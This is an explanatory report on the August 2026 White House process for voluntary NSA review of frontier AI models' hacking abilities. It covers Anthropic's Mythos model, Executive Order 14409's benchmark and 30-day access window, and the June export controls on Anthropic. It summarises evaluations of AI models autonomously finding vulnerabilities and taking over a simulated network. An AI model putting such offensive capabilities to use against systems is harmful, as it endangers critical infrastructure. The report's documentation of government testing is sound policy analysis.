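# The August 2026 White House meeting on voluntary government review of frontier AI models

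## Why Washington wanted to test AI models before release: events up to May 2026

On August 4, 2026, White House staff met privately with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller firms to discuss a voluntary process by which the US government would test the hacking abilities of the most powerful AI models before their developers release them. President Donald Trump had ordered the process on June 2 in Executive Order 14409. The administration said it had met the August 1 deadline for finishing the document that describes the process, but it declined to publish the document. Much of what the public knows about the process therefore comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

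The order was a change of course for an administration that began by repealing federal oversight of AI. The main cause of the change was one of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos Preview. The change nearly didn't happen, as Trump called off a first signing in May a few hours before the ceremony.

### Frontier models and software flaws

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write, reason and program, and can increasingly carry out long tasks on its own. The term has no fixed boundary, and the frontier moves as models improve. Many frontier models are closed, meaning that users can reach them only through the developer's service, where the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with enough hardware can download, run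 and modify the models. Nobody can recall these open-weight models once copies are in circulation.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that people often conflate under the term "cyber capability". Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software, such as a line of code that lets an outsider corrupt the computer's memory. Exploit development means working out exactly what input will use a known weakness to crash the program or make it run the intruder's own code. Attackers need both skills. Defenders need discovery so that they can repair flaws, and a working exploit helps them by proving that a suspected flaw is real. Since the same model can serve either side, it matters a good deal who gets to use it first.

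### Who does what in Washington

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), headed by Sean Cairncross, is the White House office for cybersecurity policy. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, collects foreign electronic intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, so its staff know how to both break into systems and guard them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The Treasury, under Secretary Scott Bessent, handles economic and financial policy and became interested in AI models through the banks.

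The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The government has since renamed it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is the title of its official NIST page. The center signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities in hacking, biology and chemical weapons that could threaten national security. It also examines foreign models, including GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

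### Federal testing before the spring of 2026

The federal government had been arranging access to unreleased models since 2024. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, led to the creation of an AI Safety Institute inside NIST. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, but the agreements survived. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

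The new administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI, dropping the word "safety" from its name. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes CAISI as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The change was in line with Vice President JD Vance's speech at a summit in Paris early that year, in which he said the future would be won by building, not by hand-wringing about safety.

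Even so, the testing grew. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give evaluators versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that they can measure capabilities the safeguards would block for ordinary customers.

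The order's supporters could therefore build on existing arrangements, while its critics could ask why more was needed. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, gave one reason: CAISI's staff do not necessarily have access to the classified information that would help them judge a model's dangers, or the advanced hacking skills found in parts of the national security agencies. NIST did say that the new agreements support testing in classified environments. But there was no common threshold for deciding which models were dangerous enough to need special handling, and no settled procedure for getting such a model to defenders before attackers had anything similar.

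### Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and explained why it was not releasing the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in a few weeks of use the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and the model found nearly all of them without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another, 16 years old, was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's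 access to complete control of the machine.

Anthropic said it was worried that such abilities would soon spread to people who would use them for attacks. It therefore gave the model, with up to $100 million in credits, to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before comparable models became widely available. Anthropic said it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, and that it first needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs of models in this class. Its researchers later gave exploit development as a main reason for the restriction. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says they were most troubled by the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks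 for an attack and then assemble those blocks into a complete one.

Companies that sell AI have reasons to describe their products as formidable, so outside tests matter. The British government's AI Security Institute published its test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. On expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next-best model. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack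 small, weakly defended systems once given network access, but could not say whether it could successfully attack well-defended ones.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the existing trend on benchmarks that mostly measure exploit development, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Epoch was less sure how much the model had improved at finding vulnerabilities. Records of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic's credits had also paid for much more searching. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, the model found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The jump in exploit development looks real, but earlier models with a larger budget might have found some of the same vulnerabilities.

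### The warning to the banks

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury at short notice. They wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), citing unnamed people, reports that those summoned included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, and that Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, confirmed the meeting on Fox News, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

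Hassett also said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". In its announcement, however, Anthropic described the restriction as its own decision and said that lifting it would depend on better safeguards, without mentioning official permission. Both accounts could be true, since the company did talk to officials about the model before announcing it. But it was already unclear in the first week who had decided to withhold Mythos and who could decide to release it.

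Anthropic and the government were on poor terms at the time. Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon insisted that the contract allow any lawful use and, when Anthropic refused, designated the company a supply-chain risk. The two were in court over the designation when the banks got their warning. Bessent worked around the dispute by taking his concern about the financial system to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who helped reopen communication with the company, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

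The White House then improvised its supervision of AI models, with no written rule. According to press reports that Kahn cites, it blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos but did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI and the British institute had both found GPT-5.5 to be almost as capable as Mythos, and OpenAI was offering it through a somewhat wider program of trusted users.

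### From deregulation to a draft order

By early May the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. White House officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, which drew partly on reporting by The New York Times. The options ranged from a formal government review to a lighter scheme in which officials would see new models first but could not block them. ONCD was working on a separate plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

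Senior officials disagreed in public about how far to go. Hassett suggested a licensing system like that of the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews the tests of a new drug before the maker may sell it. Wiles answered on social media that the president was not in the business of picking winners and losers. The Daily Signal quoted Bessent as describing a "very important calculus" between innovation and safety.

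They also disagreed, less publicly, about who should be in charge. The Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead through CAISI, and the intelligence agencies wanted to take over, according to a Washington Post account that Kahn relays. During the struggle, announcements of CAISI's testing disappeared from NIST's website, The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported. Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect the financial system and critical infrastructure, according to several unnamed officials cited in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). A month later, Axios heard Cairncross's side, which was that the Treasury had become too involved. A White House spokesperson, Liz Huston, said the two men were working closely together.

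On Tuesday, May 19, ONCD briefed leading companies on the planned order. *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (Srivastava, 2026), a Reuters summary of a report by The Information, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Reflection AI among those present. The Information's sources, people familiar with the matter, described a voluntary framework in which companies could share models with the government up to 90 days before public launch, but said developers would have to notify the government of major releases. The text that leaked later that week does not include this notification requirement.

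### The leaked draft

Politico appears to have published the draft first, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the full text from a source with knowledge of the negotiations. Most of the draft concerned the government's own defences. Agencies were to strengthen their networks and hire more cybersecurity specialists, and the Treasury was to form a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

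The disputed part was Section 3, which gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, in consultation with ONCD and others, to develop classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The tests would include a threshold above which the NSA's director would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model qualified, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get it early. A closing clause ruled out reading any of this as authority for mandatory licensing.

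Under the draft, the government could have access to a model for up to 90 days before the developer planned to release it "to other trusted partners". Press accounts generally described the 90 days as a period before public release, but public release might come later still, so a company could wait longer than the headlines suggested.

The day before the planned signing, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the order would also put off deciding what to do if the tests showed a model to be dangerous. The leaked draft confirms this. It contains no power to delay a model's release and doesn't say what should happen if a developer releases a model after being told it is dangerous.

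### The cancelled signing

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the Oval Office for a ceremony the next afternoon. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), officials called it off about three hours before it was due to begin, when some executives were already in the air.

Trump told reporters he postponed signing the order because "I didn't like certain aspects of it", and said he would do nothing to get in the way of America's lead over China. He had thought the order could be a "blocker", according to the longer version of his remarks in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). Some of Nextgov's unnamed sources attributed the delay to several chief executives being unable to attend the ceremony. That might explain a new date, but it doesn't explain why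 the order returned in June with a shorter access window, and Trump himself cited the order's contents.

Nearly every account identifies David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March, as an opponent of the order. Sacks had attended briefings on it that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. He then went directly to Trump, which surprised White House staff. Politico reported that he argued a voluntary review would work as a licence in practice, would slow American companies down, and could easily become mandatory under a later president. These accounts rest on unnamed officials, but they match what Sacks said publicly. On his podcast that month, he granted that the concerns about Mythos were legitimate but argued that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already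 keeping such models from the public.

Accounts differ on whether Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta helped persuade the White House to drop the order. Semafor reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that they did, and that officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office were receptive. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that both men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk called the story false, and wrote that he did not know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta also said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump afterwards. Both denials appear in *Who killed Trump's AI order*, an AFP report in The Standard. All sides agree that the conversations took place but disagree about when, and no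 public document settles the question.

Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary system, but some in the industry had practical objections. Some companies wanted the window cut from 90 days to 14, and several AI executives told WIRED that they might not be ready to share a model so far ahead of release (*The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*). One industry source asked Axios what expertise the Treasury had in software flaws, a field that CISA and NIST normally lead. The same source wondered whether a company that had given its model to the US government could still share it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

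Others wanted Trump to go further than the draft. That week Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other figures in the president's movement had written to ask him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. A poll of Republican voters found 79% in favour of government testing before release. The Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, campaigns for such rules, so the figure calls for some caution.

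Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors, supported the order, and Frazier had earlier proposed a similar review period. They still conceded several points to its opponents. A company that takes part releases its models later than one that does not. Officials who help choose the trusted partners on the basis of a secret benchmark can favour some firms over others, and a voluntary program can become the model for a compulsory one. It was also doubtful whether CAISI had enough staff for the work, given that developers had recently released six models in three months. But they argued that dropping the order would not keep the government out of AI. Officials would still get access through private channels, on terms settled case by case, and would rush to write harsher rules after a serious attack. The uneven handling of Mythos and GPT-5.5 that spring supports the claim about private access,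 while the claim about harsher rules is a forecast.

### Ninety days become thirty

Wiles took charge of an effort to revive the order, together with Bessent and Cairncross, aides told WIRED. Trump signed it on June 2, this time in private. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, judged the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. Apart from small changes of wording, Gizmodo's copy of the draft differs from the official version, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in only two ways, both in Section 3.

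The access window shrank from up to 90 days to up to 30. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes the new limit as a compromise between the national security camp and the opponents of regulation. It was still twice what some companies had asked for. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who now works at the lobbying firm BGR, called the cut a minor win for the industry but thought Sacks had "lost the war", because everything else companies had complained about remained.

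The second difference is that the draft had the agencies consult the director of NIST, while the signed order has them consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST. This gave Lutnick a formal role but no decision to make, since the NSA's director still designated the covered models. Lutnick had taken little part in drafting the order, two people told WIRED, partly because CAISI already gave him early access to new models. Within two weeks of the signing, he imposed export controls on Anthropic under powers unrelated to the order.

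## What Executive Order 14409 says

Executive Order 14409 fills three pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and instructs only federal officials. An executive order is a directive from the president to the executive branch. It can tell agencies how to use powers they already have, but it is not a statute, and a company that ignores this one breaks no law. Matt Petit makes a similar point in deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues' *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, a collection of reactions from the Atlantic Council, a think tank. He argues that fully reaching local infrastructure would take legislation at every level of government.

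Section 1 is a statement of policy, Sections 2 and 4 cover cyber defence and crime, and the disputed Section 3 covers frontier models. Section 5 is standard closing boilerplate, but parts of it affect how much Section 3 can do.

### Cyber defence and criminal enforcement

Section 2 is mostly a list of tasks with short deadlines. By July 2, thirty days after the signing, the officials responsible for military and other national security networks had to make defending them a priority. CISA had to speed up the defence of civilian agencies' systems by issuing binding operational directives, which those agencies must follow. The White House budget office had to look for existing grant money that could go to AI tools for finding software flaws. The government's personnel office had until August 1 to widen its hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

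CISA also had to help defenders outside the federal government, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools. These can include covered frontier models "where appropriate", so the same hacking ability that can justify examining a model early can also be a reason to give it to a small hospital. The schedule was awkward because CISA's directives were due a month before the agencies had to decide which models are covered. In Rosen and O’Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Jam Kraprayoon doubts that access alone will make such defenders more secure. Hospitals have tight budgets and small security teams, and would need tools that fit their work and people to help install them.

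The order kept the draft's plan for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse at the Treasury, which AI companies and infrastructure operators could join voluntarily. Because several organisations may scan the same program without knowing about each other, the clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate scanning and patching, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which to repair first. Sara Ann Brackett of the Atlantic Council found the choice of the Treasury puzzling. CISA and NIST already duplicate some of this work, and the National Vulnerability Database has a historically large backlog. Brackett expects a third agency to add to the confusion unless the other two get more resources and a clearer division of labour.

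Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use it during a break-in to commit other crimes. It cites existing statutes on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. The law firm memo *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) notes that the section creates no new offences, and *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (Cooley, 2026) adds that the order creates no new civil liability.

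The section mentions the use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to get data unlawfully. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) suggests that companies whose agents interact with outside systems check whether prosecutors could treat the agents' behaviour as unauthorised access. The Supreme Court read the computer fraud statute narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which complicates such cases.

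### Section 3(a): the benchmark and the NSA's decision

Section 3 gave three officials until August 1 to develop a way to measure models and design a framework for developers. They were the Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), acting through the NSA's director; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director. They had to consult the president's science and technology adviser, the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), and the Commerce Secretary (through the director of NIST).

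Section 3(a) requires the agencies to "develop and maintain" a classified benchmarking process for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method, like the hacking puzzles that the British AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview. The agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The clause contains no tasks, scores or examples. Cooley takes "maintain" to mean that the agencies will revise the process as frontier AI advances.

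The director of the NSA makes the determination and must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, others in the Defense Department. The order states no role in the final decision for the Treasury, which helps build the benchmark, or the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

The director, who heads an intelligence agency, makes the final decision, but the order leaves some doubt about whether that decision is to set the threshold for covered frontier models or to judge which models meet it. The order gives the director "such a determination", and the sentence before it is about determining the threshold. EY's *Executive Action Alert* says the director decides what constitutes a covered frontier model in general. Cooley, Arnold & Porter, and Rosen and O'Brien all say the director decides which individual models qualify. This second reading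 fits better with 3(b), which lets developers ask about their own models and so requires someone to answer them.

The choice of the NSA was deliberate, and unusual for commercial products. Ropes & Gray contrasts the NSA with a civilian body such as NIST, whose standards normally go through public notice and comment. Several commentators would have preferred CAISI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected their reactions in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. One of them, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, worried that having a spy agency approve a model before release could reduce trust in American AI abroad. Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council expects companies to be unsure which agency to work with, because cyber testing was already part of CAISI's job. The case for the NSA is that it has hacking expertise and classified knowledge that CAISI's staff may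 lack.

There are also good reasons to keep the test itself secret. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) strongly criticises the order but grants that a public benchmark would help adversaries work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Developers could also train their models on published questions, which would make the scores meaningless. Neither argument requires the threshold or the results to be secret. Hammond suggested that the NSA build a private test set and let anyone submit a model to be run against it, much as AI companies publish scores on dangerous capabilities without publishing the questions. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, pointed out that most researchers at AI companies have no security clearance, so secrecy may prevent them from knowing whether the model they are training falls under the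 order.

Even with the right experts, the threshold is hard to set because a model's abilities aren't fixed, as Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations explains in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*. A model that looks unremarkable when tested alone can become a potent hacking tool once someone connects it to other software and lets it work through a long task automatically. The agencies therefore have to decide how many tools and how much time to give a model during the test, and that choice could change whether the model meets the threshold.

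It is also unclear how many models the threshold would cover. Sacks said officials had agreed that the order would apply only to a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capabilities, such as Mythos, and not to incremental updates such as the move from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8. That may have been the officials' intention, but section 3(a) refers only to a threshold. Unless the agencies kept raising the threshold, ordinary updates would eventually pass it as models improved.

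The category covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. Theo Bearman, a contributor to Rosen and O'Brien, wants the test to also cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and the ability to speed up AI research. O'Brien is more concerned about models that companies use internally and never release. Section 3(a) does not exclude them, but the access period in 3(b) counts back from a planned release, so a model with no planned release has no access period.

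### Section 3(b): what developers may do

Under 3(b), the agencies must design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". It has to let a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early.

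A developer that hands over an unreleased model takes a commercial risk. The model may have cost a great deal to train, and if its weights leaked, others could run it without paying and without its safeguards. The order therefore makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and on how the government may use the model and what it may disclose. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or misuses the model.

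The order doesn't specify any of these protections. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* lists what companies would still have to negotiate, including what material they hand over, how officials handle trade secrets and model weights, and who else receives the model. Arnold & Porter adds unsettled questions about liability, legal privilege and the Freedom of Information Act, under which the public can request government records. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 might provide some protection, but when the order came out, Congress had extended that law only to September 30, 2026. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that a party could enforce in court against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would need to sue under a signed agreement or some other law.

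Bearman assumes that agencies will use the 30 days both to evaluate the model and to strengthen their own defences with it. Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council expects the benchmarking to give the United States an intelligence advantage over time, because it will show how far each new model can go in an attack and so inform American offensive doctrine. The order neither permits nor forbids offensive use of a submitted model. Three days after signing it, Trump issued a separate memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs the national security agencies to work with industry to give their own staff broad access to the most advanced models.

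The choice of trusted partners could matter commercially too. A bank or software company that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors can repair its systems sooner and may build products sooner. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners. The order gives only their purpose, which is to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, so almost any large technology company could argue that it fits.

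### The 30-day clock

The 30-day period in the signed order comes before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. The chosen companies and infrastructure operators come next, and the public comes later, if at all. Many accounts misread this period, much as the press had misread the draft's 90 days. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) says the government receives models 30 days before their public release, and the introduction to the Atlantic Council's collection makes the same mistake. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) described the period correctly on the day of the signing.

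Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model, Heron, to a group of banks and power companies on October 1 and to release it to the public six weeks later, on November 12.

| | What the order provides | The common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Government access can begin | September 1 | October 13 |
| Trusted partners get Heron | October 1 | October 1 |
| The public gets Heron | November 12 | November 12 |

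The order's actual text lets officials see Heron 72 days before the public does. Under the misreading, they would first see it twelve days after the banks did, too late to help choose who got early access. The order sets no length for the period between the partners' access and public release, and 3(b) doesn't mention public release.

Thirty days is the maximum for the government's access period, so the developer could offer Heron on September 20 and give officials only eleven days with it. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that the government has no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for giving its view on the partners. If the developer asked about Heron on August 10 and got no answer until September 15, it would have to cut the access period to 16 days or postpone the partners' release to October 15. If officials then objected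 to one of the banks, the developer could legally go ahead anyway, since the order has no procedure for settling the disagreement and gives nobody the power to stop the developer.

Sacks called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" that would let companies take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). That is true for a developer that would have spent September on its own final tests, but one that was ready to give Heron to the banks on September 1 would lose a month. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues note in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that if the new model fixes a security flaw in the current one, users may have to live with the flaw for a month longer.

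Mowshowitz worries that the wait could also shut out independent testers, such as the British AI Security Institute and the nonprofit METR, or the security teams at Google and Microsoft. That depends on who counts as a trusted partner, a term the order doesn't define.

People also disagree about whether 30 days is long enough to be useful. Ball asked what the intelligence agencies could do in that time to make a model safer, and thought the benefit was "barely articulable". Bearman shares some of this concern, but wants agencies to use the whole window and sees a case for longer ones, because outside evaluators have had trouble reaching firm conclusions in the short periods that companies gave them. He also wants the framework to specify what a company should do about the findings before it passes the model on, which the order leaves out.

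### Section 3(c): the clause on licensing

Section 3(c) says that nothing in Section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. Preclearance means having to get official approval before acting.

The clause prevents an agency from citing Section 3 as its authority for a licensing rule, but it doesn't prevent the agency from using authority from another source. Section 5(a) confirms this by preserving the powers the law already gives departments and agencies. Supporters and lawyers often describe the clause as a ban, which is stronger than its wording. Sacks said the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, and Petit and Hayes and colleagues use similar language.

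The difference soon mattered in practice, because Section 3(c) did not prevent the June export controls on Anthropic, which HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes.

Mowshowitz understates the clause's effect when he writes that it "does exactly nothing". Without it, an agency might have claimed that the president had told it to set up a licensing system. Officials who want such a system must now find a legal basis outside Section 3. EY thinks mandatory preclearance would probably need an act of Congress, except where the government sets conditions on what it buys. However, this president or a later one could amend or revoke the order, including the clause, without asking Congress.

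### The label that a company cannot decline

Developers can choose whether to hand over a model, but not whether it is assessed. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objected to this on the day of the signing. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post that Breaking Defense quotes. He also complained that the NSA would base its decision on a classified benchmark that companies can neither see nor contest.

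The text largely supports him. In Section 3, the word "voluntary" appears only in 3(b). The duty to assess in 3(a) applies to "AI models" in general, with no exception for developers that stay out of the framework. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its own result. The order also doesn't provide for an appeal.

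The order assigns the assessment of models to the agencies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet issued with the order, makes this sound milder. It describes the benchmark as one "against which industry may assess their models", as though companies would decide whether to use it. Under 3(b), a developer can ask about its model and would presumably get an answer, which partly addresses Koopman's complaint about secrecy, but it would have no way to challenge that answer.

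In practice, the NSA can only test a model that it can access. It can use a closed model once it is on sale, much as any customer would, and it can download an open-weight model. The order gives the agency no power to demand a model that a company has not released, so testing before release depends on the developer's cooperation or on access that the government has under some other arrangement. Koopman's point is strongest for models that are already on the market.

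The label also has little effect by itself. Under the order, it makes a model eligible for early government access and for CISA's efforts to supply defenders, but it places no duties on the developer. Its effects outside the order could be larger. WilmerHale expects parts of the framework to appear in government contracts and in security guidance for regulated industries. Ropes & Gray thinks that if most large developers take part, participation could become the standard of care, the level of caution expected of a responsible company. These are lawyers' forecasts from the first weeks after the signing. Whether a company could really refuse came into question that same month.

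### What the order leaves open

On July 9, about three weeks before the August deadline, the Congressional Research Service, which provides analysis to members of Congress, published its explanation of the order. It found several important matters unsettled, including the meaning of the order's central term, "covered frontier model," which the order never defines. The order leaves the definition to the agencies, and because the benchmarking process is classified, they could define the term without the public learning the definition.

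The order provides no new money. Agencies must carry it out with funds Congress has already approved, and Section 5(b) makes implementation subject to the availability of those funds. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its budget for fiscal year 2027. The Congressional Research Service could not tell what resources the benchmarking would need or which organisations should do the technical work. Testing a frontier model thoroughly takes specialists and computing power, so a shortage of either could make the 30 days much less useful.

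The order sets no penalty for developers that decline to take part. Arnold & Porter cautions that agencies could invent incentives for joining, because the order doesn't address the consequences of staying out. The Congressional Research Service warns that the government could miss risks if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Developers that join may face probing questions about their model's design and training data, and about the results of their own attempts to make it misbehave. The concentration of sensitive information about the most capable models would make federal systems an attractive target for spies and criminals.

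The analysis leaves Congress to consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release. It also suggests looking at how the June action against Anthropic might affect companies' willingness to comply with the order.

Finally, the order doesn't require the agencies to publish the framework. They had to "design" it by August 1, but Section 3 didn't require them to release it, report on it or put it into operation by a particular date. The order doesn't make the framework secret either, since the word "classified" applies only to the benchmarking process. Hickok objected in June that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. She also saw no way for the public to get the criteria or the results through freedom of information requests. The order doesn't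 mention such requests, so the usual exemptions would apply, including the one for classified material. Officials could therefore meet the August deadline and show the framework only to the companies they invited to join it.

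## Government intervention in model releases, June and July 2026

The agencies had until August 1 to design the framework. Developers kept releasing models in the meantime, and officials dealt with each release separately. In June they used export law to force Anthropic's two newest models off the market, and two weeks later they had OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Executive Order 14409 was not the legal basis for either step.

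### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic says the US government, the British AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

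At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick telling it to stop giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a memo by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

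Lutnick wrote in the letter, which Reuters saw the following Monday, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026). He required a licence to export either model to any destination or transfer it to a foreign national in the United States, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

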